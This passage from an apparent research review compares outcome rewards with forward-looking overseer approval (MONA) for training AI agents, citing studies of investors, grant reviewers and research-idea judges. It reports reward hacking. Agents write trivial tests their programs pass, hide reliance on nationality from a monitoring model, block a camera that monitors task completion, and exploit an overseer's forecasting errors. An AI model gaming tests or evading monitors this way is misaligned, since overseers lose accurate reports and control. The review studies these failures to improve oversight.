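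Burch and colleagues also adjust for the random choices of players whose strategies they know. They prove that the method is unbiased and report that it can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. Researchers now use it to test language models. In *PokerSkill* (2026), 5,000 adjusted hands give about as precise an estimate as 150,000 unadjusted ones. Playing 150,000 hands would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each version tested.

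A biased forecaster makes this method's score noisier but doesn't push it in one direction, whereas under forward-looking approval the same bias directly distorts the reward. The actual result still counts, however, so an agent that could rig it would still benefit. The method also depends on knowing the probability of each chance event. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), it becomes less powerful when researchers know fewer of the players' strategies.

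### Longer tasks without an answer key

Overseers of long AI tasks rarely know the probabilities of different outcomes. Nobody can calculate the chance that a software design will still work well in a year, so the overseer can't check afterwards whether 70% was a good forecast. The result may not settle this either, because people can disagree about whether the design worked well.

Overseers also get feedback much more slowly than poker players. An online player sees 60 to 80 results an hour at a single table, while an overseer following week-long projects one at a time would need almost 29 years to see 1,500 results. A developer could run many projects at once, but the same luck might affect all their results. Experience from past hands also remains useful because the rules of poker stay the same, whereas software tools and AI models change, so an overseer's experience with last year's projects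 may be misleading.

The experiments on forecasting also tested a narrower skill than judging plans. Liley and Rakow's players estimated the chances of particular cards, and Linnet and colleagues left out betting and bluffing. The players' accuracy is therefore closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect from an overseer. Nobody in those experiments gained by making a hand look stronger than it was, whereas an agent trained with forward-looking approval gets a higher reward when its plan looks better to the overseer.

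## What investing and venture funding show

Entrepreneurs raise money by making a plan look strong to investors, who must accept or reject it years before they learn whether it works. That puts investors in much the same position as an overseer who gives forward-looking approval. In investing, once the results are known, clients also judge how well someone has managed their money.

### Rewarding an adviser's luck

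Economists paired 134 students in a laboratory in Tilburg, in the Netherlands, to test whether clients reward good decisions or good luck. In each pair, an adviser divided the client's 100 points between a safe option and a gamble. The gamble made a profit of 250% one time in three and otherwise lost the whole stake, for an average gain of about 17%. The client saw the stake and could give the adviser up to 100 points from a separate fund. Each pair played five rounds, so clients had good reason to reward the kind of decision they wanted repeated.

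In 34 pairs the client chose the reward before learning the result, and in 33 pairs afterwards.

| When the client chose the reward | Average reward if the gamble won | Average reward if it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| After the result | 28.8 | 10.5 |

Chance alone decided the result, and the clients already knew the stake, so they could learn nothing about the adviser's decision from the result. The result still changed the average reward by 18 points. The medical experiments couldn't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Here, knowing about a win raised the average reward by about 10 points, and knowing about a loss lowered it by about 8.

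After a win, clients also gave about 0.46 points more for each extra point the adviser had staked. After a loss, the size of the stake made no clear difference. The gamble wins a third of the time, so each extra point staked earned the adviser about 0.15 points on average. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to bet more. Clients who chose the reward in advance showed no clear preference for larger stakes.

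In a second experiment, with 297 people online, most disliked larger bets made on their behalf, even though the gamble was profitable on average. An imaginary adviser had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of each person's $10,000 into the same gamble. People who didn't know the result rated their satisfaction with the decision at 4.39 out of 7 for the small stake and 2.39 for the large one. Those who learned that the gamble had won were much more satisfied with the decision, even though a separate question let them say how pleased they were with the result. Learning that it had lost had a weaker effect.

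Earlier research, including Ratner and Herbst's *When good decisions have bad outcomes* (2005), found that bad results have a stronger effect than good ones. Which has the stronger effect seems to depend on the situation, so a developer can't assume that outcome-biased raters will make an agent cautious or reckless.

In a third experiment, 162 clients each asked for one of five levels of risk before the adviser invested. Clients whose adviser ignored the request and won rated their satisfaction with the decision at 1.1 on average, where zero is neutral, compared with 0.6 for clients whose adviser followed the request and lost. After a loss, clients clearly preferred advisers who had done as they asked, but after a win they showed no clear preference. If users rated finished AI tasks the same way, an agent that nearly always succeeded would have little incentive to follow instructions about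 how to do the work.

### Investors who misremember their forecasts

An investor who wants to learn from a bad forecast has to remember it correctly. Monti and Legrenzi (2009), in *Investment Decision-Making and Hindsight Bias*, asked 25 economics students and 35 financial managers from an Italian bank to read an article about an imaginary economy and forecast its growth, inflation and investment returns. Two weeks later, a randomly chosen test group read how the economy had developed, and everyone tried to recall their forecasts. In the test group, 65% of the managers and 45% of the students showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been.

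This doesn't show that professionals are worse than students, because a gap of 20 percentage points could have arisen by chance even if all 60 people had been in the test group. Monti and Legrenzi also don't report how often the control group's memories shifted in the same direction. But the results don't suggest that working in finance protects people from the bias.

### Start-up pitches

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, found that start-ups with more positive pitches were more likely to win funding but did worse afterwards. The working-paper version covers 1,139 videos that start-ups made between 2010 and 2019 for five American accelerators, programmes that give young companies advice and a small investment. Half of the videos lasted 68 seconds or less. Software rated the speakers' facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words, and Hu and Ma combined the ratings into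 one measure of how positive each pitch was. People who compared pairs of pitches agreed with the software almost 90% of the time about which was more positive.

The accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Wording also mattered, which is relevant to written plans. Start-ups that used more friendly words did better, while those that used more words about their ability did worse.

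Hu and Ma checked whether the more cheerful founders were also better founders, which would justify investors in favouring them. Accounting for founders' education and experience reduced the estimated effect of a positive pitch only slightly. Among start-ups that had received early funding, a company whose pitch was one standard deviation more positive (a typical difference between pitches) was 9 percentage points less likely to raise more venture capital and 4 points less likely to still have a working website.

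Investors' bias toward cheerful founders can produce this pattern even if cheerfulness doesn't harm a company. Suppose true quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 among both cheerful and subdued founders. Investors fund everyone they rate at 60 or above, but they add 10 points for cheerfulness. The subdued founders they fund have a true quality between 60 and 100, or 80 on average. The cheerful ones range from 50 to 100 and average 75. Cheerful founders therefore get funded more often but do worse on average once funded.

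Hu and Ma prefer this explanation, but it assumes that quality varies similarly among both kinds of founder. Few of the companies were old enough to have gone public, so the study also provides little evidence about the rare, enormous successes that investors hope for.

A further experiment tested whether people fund positive founders because they expect them to succeed or just because they like funding them. At Yale, 102 management students each watched ten pitches, chose which companies to fund and estimated each company's chance of survival. All had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance, and they earned course credit for good choices and accurate estimates. When a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, the students' estimate of the company's chance of survival was 2 percentage points higher, although companies with more positive pitches were less likely to survive. Hu and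 Ma attribute about 82% of the effect on funding to mistaken beliefs and 18% to taste. Asking an overseer for an honest forecast instead of a general impression would therefore leave most of this error in place, because the forecast would reflect the same mistaken beliefs.

Enthusiasm can also backfire. National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm* describes research in which 1,811 potential investors watched Kickstarter crowdfunding videos. Dong Liu, one of the researchers, explained that people doubt a presentation when they think the presenter is trying to manage their impression. An agent whose overseer reacted this way would learn a calmer manner instead.

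### Initial scores and later returns

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) uses records from a successful venture capital firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The firm's partners scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. Companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as companies that failed.

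Venture returns are hard to predict partly because a few companies produce most of the money. Of the American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total return.

Even so, the correlation of 0.1 may understate the partners' foresight, because it covers only the companies they chose to fund. The average venture capital firm considers about 200 companies a year and invests in four. Nobody learns what the other 196 would have done with the money. If the partners are good at rejecting weak companies, the ones they fund will all be fairly strong, which leaves little variation for the scores to explain.

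The table shows how large this effect can be if scores and true quality both follow bell curves and the firm funds the highest-scoring 2% of companies.

| Correlation between score and quality, all companies | Same correlation, funded companies only | Share of all companies that are worse than a funded company of average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 89% |
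| 0.7 | 0.31 | 95% |

A correlation of 0.1 among funded companies could therefore come from partners whose scores correlate at 0.3 with quality across all the companies they see, which would be useful foresight. It could also come from partners with hardly any foresight who pick companies on other grounds, and we can't tell which from the records of funded companies. Real returns are also far more uneven than a bell curve.

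Funding can also make investors' forecasts look more accurate than they were. A company that investors like receives money, advice and contacts, which may help it succeed even if the investors were wrong about the idea.

### Following every idea

A fair test of foresight would follow every proposal, including unpopular ones, and keep the judges' opinions from affecting how the proposals fared. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, came close to this by studying 652 ventures at a free service that matches entrepreneurs from MIT with volunteer mentors. A staff member wrote a short summary of each idea in a standard format, without jargon or sales language. The service sent each summary to an average of 144 experienced business people, who independently decided whether they wanted to work with the venture. The entrepreneurs never learned how many had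 said yes, and a popular idea did not entitle them to more mentoring.

About 22% of the ventures went on to make regular sales. A venture was about 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so when the mentors' interest in it was one standard deviation higher. The result was similar among 259 ventures that had hardly used the service, so extra help from mentors probably doesn't explain it.

Scott and colleagues then looked only at ventures that had raised money from professional investors, and found that the mentors' interest no longer predicted sales. The selection problem would produce this result, but only about 120 ventures had raised such money, so they could have missed a modest relationship.

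The mentors showed foresight about hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not about consumer products, websites or business software. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, reports the same division among 537 ventures. Scott and colleagues suggest that a company built on a patent or research tends to keep its original idea, while a software company can cheaply try one idea after another. The mentors may therefore have judged software ideas that the companies later dropped.

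Industry experience again made less difference than one might expect. In the sectors where the mentors showed foresight, interest from mentors who had worked mainly in the venture's own industry did not predict success, but interest from the other mentors did. This doesn't show that specialists are individually worse judges, because there were nearly four times as many of the other mentors, so their combined opinion contained less noise.

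Experts at a programme for inventors forecast well too. They rated 559 new product ideas on 37 features, and Åstebro and Koehler found that their forecasts accurately ranked the ideas by their chance of reaching the market. Scott and colleagues object that the inventors in a similar study of Canadian inventions learned the experts' opinion, so some bad forecasts may have come true because they persuaded inventors to give up.

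### Ideas that divide the judges

Suppose three judges give one start-up scores of 4, 4 and 4 out of 7, and give another 1, 4 and 7. Both average 4, but the second may be the better investment. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 2,650 start-ups in 67 competitions, where at least three judges independently scored each start-up. Among start-ups with equal average scores, those that divided the judges later raised more money, earned more revenue and were more likely to end in a successful sale or stock market listing, but were no more likely to fail. The relationship was strongest for start-ups with unusual descriptions.

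Gius argues that an idea everyone likes soon attracts competitors, whereas a good idea that many people reject gives its founders time to build a lead. His main example is Airbnb, which the investor Fred Wilson turned down because he and his senior colleagues couldn't picture air mattresses in living rooms as the next hotel rooms, although junior members of his team were enthusiastic.

An agent repairing a program has no competitors, so the explanation may not apply to it. But if a developer used a panel's average score as the reward, the two start-ups in the example would get the same reward. Likewise, an unusual plan that only one of two overseers understood would get no more reward than a plan both found mediocre.

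### When experience produces good intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough that what the expert sees helps predict what happens later, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those regularities. Confidence is not a sign that either condition holds.

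| | Poker hand | Start-up | Long, one-off agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the result | About a minute | Years | Days to years |
| Similar cases to learn from | Thousands, under fixed rules | Few, in changing markets | Few, with changing tools |
| Can anyone calculate the right answer? | Often | No | Rarely |

Poker meets both conditions fairly well, at least for estimating the chances of particular cards. A venture investor learns much more slowly. The earlier comparison of plans A and B needed about 200 trials of each, and a firm that makes four investments a year would take 50 years to make 200 in total.

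Investors also can't check a forecast by calculation. In 1999 two firms each put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 one of these stakes was worth over $4 billion. Other investors had turned Google down. As Kerr and colleagues point out, Google was entering a crowded market and could easily have become another search engine among many. Nobody can calculate its chance of success in 1999, so we can't conclude from its success that the investors who refused had judged badly.

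The MIT mentors also had slow feedback, but their opinions still had some predictive value in the technical sectors. This conflicts less with Kahneman and Klein than it may seem to, because their conditions concern one expert's intuition, while the mentors' prediction combined the opinions of more than a hundred people and worked only where ideas tended to stay the same.

### Approving long, one-off tasks

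An overseer of long agent tasks is probably better at rejecting weak plans than at ranking good ones. Early in training, this may be enough. But an agent that receives low approval for weak plans will stop proposing them, and the overseer will then mostly choose between plans that all look good. If the agent's proposals came to resemble the top-scoring 2% in the table above, a correlation of 0.3 between approval and quality would fall to 0.10. The reward would become less informative as training went on, even if the agent never learned to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

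Approval should also be more accurate when an early decision, such as which chemical to test, determines most of what follows than when the agent can easily change course. MONA reduces this problem by having the overseer score each step as the agent reaches it, but the overseer still has to imagine later changes of course when scoring the first steps.

How a plan reaches the overseer may also matter. The MIT mentors read neutral summaries by a staff member, while the accelerators watched founders promote themselves. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the summaries made the mentors more accurate, but an agent that writes its own proposals is in the same position as the founders.

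Venture investors deal with weak foresight by paying for a cheap test before they commit. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. Suppose a test would give a good result 10% of the time, and the project would then have a 10% chance of working. After a good result, funding the project would earn $890 on average, net of its $110 cost. Since only one test in ten gives a good result, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89.

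An overseer can approve a test of this kind even if they can't tell whether the project will work. The agent will then abandon the project nine times out of ten, and an overseer who scored only afterwards might call the test a waste.

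## Research proposals scored before and after they were carried out

Investors see outcomes only for the companies they fund. Researchers at Stanford University avoided this problem by randomly assigning people research ideas to carry out, whether or not reviewers had liked them. Some of the ideas came from a language model, so this is the closest existing test of how well people judge AI-written plans in advance.

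### Scoring the ideas on paper

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting a language model, for example to make it state fewer falsehoods. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. One author also hand-picked a separate set of the best AI ideas. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether a person or the AI had written it.

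Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. For novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.84, the AI ideas chosen by the AI itself 5.64, and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness, but that difference could be due to chance.

The scores were noisy. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 72% for reviews of finished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement about an idea (0.85) but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

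### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 other researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea from them without learning its source, and wrote a short paper on the results. They spent an average of 103 hours each. A group of 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

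| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores of AI and human ideas really fell by the same amount. All four p-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

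The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures before anyone carried them out. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each project counted as one data point. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

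An overseer with this error would favour AI proposals too much when comparing them with human ones. Training usually compares an agent's proposals only with each other, so the error matters there only if it favours some of them over others, such as those that make ambitious promises. Nobody trained a model on the first set of scores, so training did not produce the error in this study, though a model could learn to exploit it.

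### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Some of the first reviewers scored proposals as though the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". A forecast would also account for the chance of failure. If an idea has a 20% chance of working and would deserve 8 points if it worked and 3 if it didn't, its expected score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4, but a reviewer who assumes success would give it 8.

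Nearly all the later reviewers considered how well the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with better methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy use of computing power, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. An attentive reviewer could have spotted some of these problems in the proposal. For example, a method that calls a language model many times will obviously need a lot of computing power.

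One AI proposal called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The person who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. The first reviewer had given credit for human ratings, which are easy to propose but expensive to collect.

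### Other explanations for the fall

Changes like this one explain little of the result. The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea, mostly to details such as datasets. Six AI ideas lost their human ratings, but the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out. Reviewers also judged the AI and human projects about equally faithful to the original proposals.

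The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. Less effort might have produced worse results, or they might have stopped early because the ideas weren't working. Reviewers rated code quality the same for both groups.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because they were partly due to luck. The AI ideas that people carried out averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The human ideas that people carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for the full set. If these differences were entirely due to luck, the AI scores would have fallen by about 0.5 points and the human scores would have risen by about 0.3. Regression to the mean therefore accounts for at most 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference,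 leaving at least about one point unexplained.

The second scores are also human judgments, and outcome bias may have affected them. The AI ideas' novelty score fell by a point, even though a disappointing result is little evidence of whether anyone had tried the idea before. The effectiveness score is less open to this bias because it measures whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments.

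Within each group, the scores given before the ideas were carried out hardly predicted the scores given afterward. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones. But with only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and noise in both sets of scores would lower the measured correlation even if reviewers had some foresight. The study therefore can't rule out that reviewers can tell good AI ideas from bad ones.

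### Predicting which idea will work

A more direct test is to ask experts which of two ideas will perform better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using 45 pairs of ideas from published papers and experts in the relevant topics. The majority view of five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss, but with so few pairs their true accuracy could be as high as about 63%. The experts were often misled when the less effective idea involved more complicated mathematics, and an overseer with the same weakness would reward an agent for adding equations.

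Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it the ability to search the literature. It got 64.4% of the same pairs right. It scored 77% on a larger set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some written by AI. Training on past results can therefore give an AI overseer some foresight. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to small models with 8 billion parameters.

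In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts know which results they can predict. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and about 5% of the time on questions they thought only an experiment could answer. Language models were much worse at judging which results they could predict.

The strongest recent models can forecast the results of their own experiments to some extent. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six of them propose 415 small experiments based on new papers and state the chance that each would pass a threshold the model had set. The average squared error of these forecasts was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always giving the usual success rate. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments, did about as well, so the models that proposed the experiments had no clear advantage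 in knowledge over this kind of overseer.

Choosing the best experiment was harder. The models' top choice matched the experiment that AI auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model wrote first did about as well. When models ranked experiments as outside judges, they put original extensions of the paper first less often than random picking would have. An agent trained on such rankings would learn to propose obvious next steps. Kanke had no human judges for comparison, and the auditors saw the results before ranking the experiments.

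### Grant scores and later output

Grant reviewers make similar forecasts about much larger projects. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The relationship remained after they accounted for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers were not just rewarding reputation.

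This is better evidence of foresight than the 43 Stanford projects, though citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Like the records of venture capital firms, the data leave out rejected proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that scores predicted productivity poorly among the best-rated fifth of applications. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

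### Rewarding ideas by testing them

Developers could avoid relying on forecasts by running every idea and rewarding the result. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code and tests them automatically. In one task, the model proposed ways to improve how a small language model is trained in mathematics. The reward for each idea was the small model's accuracy, and ideas whose code failed received no reward.

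Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not improve. In a second task, training a language model more efficiently, the AI increasingly repeated two simple ideas. One replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The AI also spent less and less time thinking, probably because longer thinking led to complicated ideas that often failed to run.

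Suppose a simple change always runs and reaches 50% accuracy, while an ambitious one reaches 70% but runs only 60% of the time. If failed runs score zero, their average rewards are 0.50 and 0.42, so training favours the simple change. A researcher would prefer the ambitious idea, because they can fix the code or try again and keep the best result.

Si and colleagues also used the results without retraining any models, by showing stronger models the ideas that had worked and asking for improvements. This search raised accuracy in the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The loss of variety therefore came from training for a high average reward, and training for high average approval could cause it too.

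Outcome rewards also needed protection against cheating. Early in development, some ideas changed the language model in ways that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to lock down the final test.

### Rewarding ideas by forecasting their results

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run could cost over $16 million. Developers have therefore begun to reward research plans without carrying them out.

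*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a language model grades each plan against criteria taken from research papers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PaperGym* that the question can reveal the criteria, so that a model earns reward by paraphrasing the question. They measured leakage of 12% to 34% in existing datasets and reduced it to 3.7% in their own.

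Other developers train on predicted results. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents for data science competitions. Before training, their larger agent outperformed 9.6% of human entrants on average. Training on predictions alone raised this to 16.1%, and training on real results to 18.8%. When they checked about a tenth of the groups of attempts against real results and used those results to correct the predictions, the agent reached 21.6% in less than a third of the computing time. Correcting systematic error helped more than reducing noise, as theory would suggest.

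Lin and colleagues measured how training changed the accuracy of the forecasts. Their overseer, GPT-6 Sol, was given the results of 100 earlier experiments and predicted how much each proposal would improve a language model. It picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing.

The agent had learned to make proposals that the overseer overrated. For one family of language models, the overseer expected a certain change to help, but it did harm. The share of the agent's proposals for that family that included this change rose from 30% to 79%. In another version, the researchers regularly tested some of the highest-rated proposals and showed the overseer the results. The share of proposals with the harmful change then fell to 8%, and the overseer's accuracy stayed above 60%.

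Even an overseer that received no new results during training could be useful. Lin and colleagues gave one such overseer 200 earlier results instead of 100. On average, the agent's proposals made language models worse before training with this overseer and better afterward. The improvement was about 87% as large as with regular testing, which used the same total number of real experiments.

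## Training experiments with forward-looking approval

Lin and colleagues rewarded each research proposal as a single step, whereas MONA is meant for tasks with several steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards in three multi-step environments, including the test-writing task described earlier.

| | Test-driven development | Loan applications | Camera Dropbox |
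|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | An exact calculation, and a small neural network in further tests |
| Steps per episode | 2 | 2 | Up to 50 |
| Runs of each method | 10 | 5 | 10 with the neural network |
| Source of approval | A language model that checks the tests | A language model that looks for mentions of nationality | Values computed from the intended solution |
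| Ordinary training | Weak tests and bad programs | Decisions that depended on nationality | Blocked the camera |
| MONA | Better tests and programs | Decisions that ignored nationality | Did the task as intended |

### Writing tests and judging loans

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, was already good at simple programming problems, so Farquhar's team told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and measured its true performance with separate, more thorough tests.

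Both agents wrote better programs after 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests. For a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using a list that was already in order. Its program passed every test by returning the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

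The agent and the rater were both copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only the agent was instructed to program badly, so the rater started out more competent. MONA is intended for cases where the agent is more competent than the rater. The rater's failure to consider test coverage also gave it no direct reason to prefer lazy tests, whereas a person who liked short, tidy tests might have preferred them.

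In the loan task, the agent summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The applications were invented and the data were deliberately unfair. Whether the applicant earned more than they spent predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. The agent received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

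0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

A second language model penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent still scored well above 0.4 and was almost never penalised. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality influenced its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

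In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The loan task is therefore good evidence that myopic optimization removes the incentive for this hack, but it provides little evidence about the effects of good or bad approval.

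### Pushing boxes past a camera

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn almost 2 points.

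The main results come from value iteration, a method that calculates the best action in every situation by working backwards from the end. Farquhar's team computed the approval similarly. They found the best strategy for someone who wants exactly one box in the hole, and used that strategy's expected future reward as the forecast of an overseer who knows the intended solution perfectly.

With this approval, the agent trained with MONA pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. A small neural network trained with MONA gave the same result, averaged over ten runs, while ordinary training taught it to block the camera. A network that always hacked at the start of MONA training learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new network did, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

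Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to produce multi-step hacking, so the results can't show how often it would occur elsewhere. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but they ended up bidding competitively with or without MONA, so there was no collusion to prevent.

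### Counting rewards from the next few steps

The optimization horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. MONA counts only the current step, and ordinary reinforcement learning counts everything to the end of the episode. A developer can also choose something in between, which the paper calls M-step myopia. The agent then maximises the expected value of

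r^I(step i) + γ r^I(step i+1) + … + γᴹ r^I(step i+M) + r^A(step i+M+1)

where r^I is the immediate reward for a step and r^A is the overseer's approval. If M is 2, an action gets credit for its own reward, the rewards from the next two steps, and the overseer's forecast at the step after those. Lowering γ would make distant rewards fade gradually. This formula can give nearby rewards almost full weight while ignoring all rewards beyond the horizon.

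In the gridworld, agents with longer horizons hacked more often. But an intermediate horizon can be useful because the intended solution takes fewer steps than the hack. If an agent needs 7 steps to push one box into the hole and 16 to block the camera and deliver both boxes, a horizon of 10 steps includes the reward for the intended solution but not the reward for the second box.

The researchers confirmed this pattern by changing how many boxes it took to block the camera. The harder the hack was, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning it. In practice, a developer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

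An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the better-looking second step leads to a large loss later.

### Random errors in the approval

Farquhar and colleagues next made the gridworld's overseer less accurate by adding random errors that averaged zero to its scores. In one test, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as a box is worth. That is far larger than the difference between some good and bad moves, since a wrong turn may add only two steps and lose 0.02 points. If the errors are independent, the overseer would score the better of two such moves higher only about 51% of the time.

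Agents trained with MONA did the intended task less consistently as the errors grew. But even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking. With a longer horizon, the agent's training includes the real reward for delivering a box and depends less on the overseer's forecasts.

The claim that MONA tolerates noisy approval therefore needs some qualification. With very noisy approval, good performance required a longer horizon than MONA's single step, and too long a horizon brings the hack back. Fully myopic agents also hacked more with very noisy approval than with none, presumably because some random errors favoured steps towards the hack. But without approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

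Value iteration uses a fixed table of forecasts, so each of these errors stayed the same whenever the agent reached that situation. This made them harsher than ordinary noise, which would average out over repeated ratings. But they were milder in that they didn't consistently favour any kind of step.

People's errors are often systematic. Suppose an overseer always thinks that a box in front of the camera is safely out of the way, and gives a high score to any step that moves one there. Even with a horizon of one, the agent would learn to block the camera because each step towards doing so was approved. Once the camera was blocked, each box would earn its point immediately, so even a myopic agent would have reason to deliver both. The experiments with random errors can't show how well MONA would cope with an overseer like this.

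### Letting another model finish the task

If people's forecasts are biased, a simulation of what would happen next could replace them. The researchers tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model (one that training didn't change) read it and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The agent's later decisions no longer affected the reward for its summary, so it had no reason to coordinate with its next step. It still learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, and the decisions again changed when the applicant's nationality was changed. The hack returned even though optimization was still myopic, because the approval now depended on a result that the hack improved.

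This raises a question about the original experiment, since a summary that influences any reader could count as a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to the frozen model throughout training. The frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own at first, but only about half as much by the end. The ordinary agent had first learned a hack that worked on an untrained reader, and then a better one that needed both steps.

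RLHS shows raters simulated consequences, which is meant to reduce single-step problems such as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it would be safer for future superhuman models to keep forecasts independent of results and deal with single-step hacking in other ways.

### Six ways to construct approval

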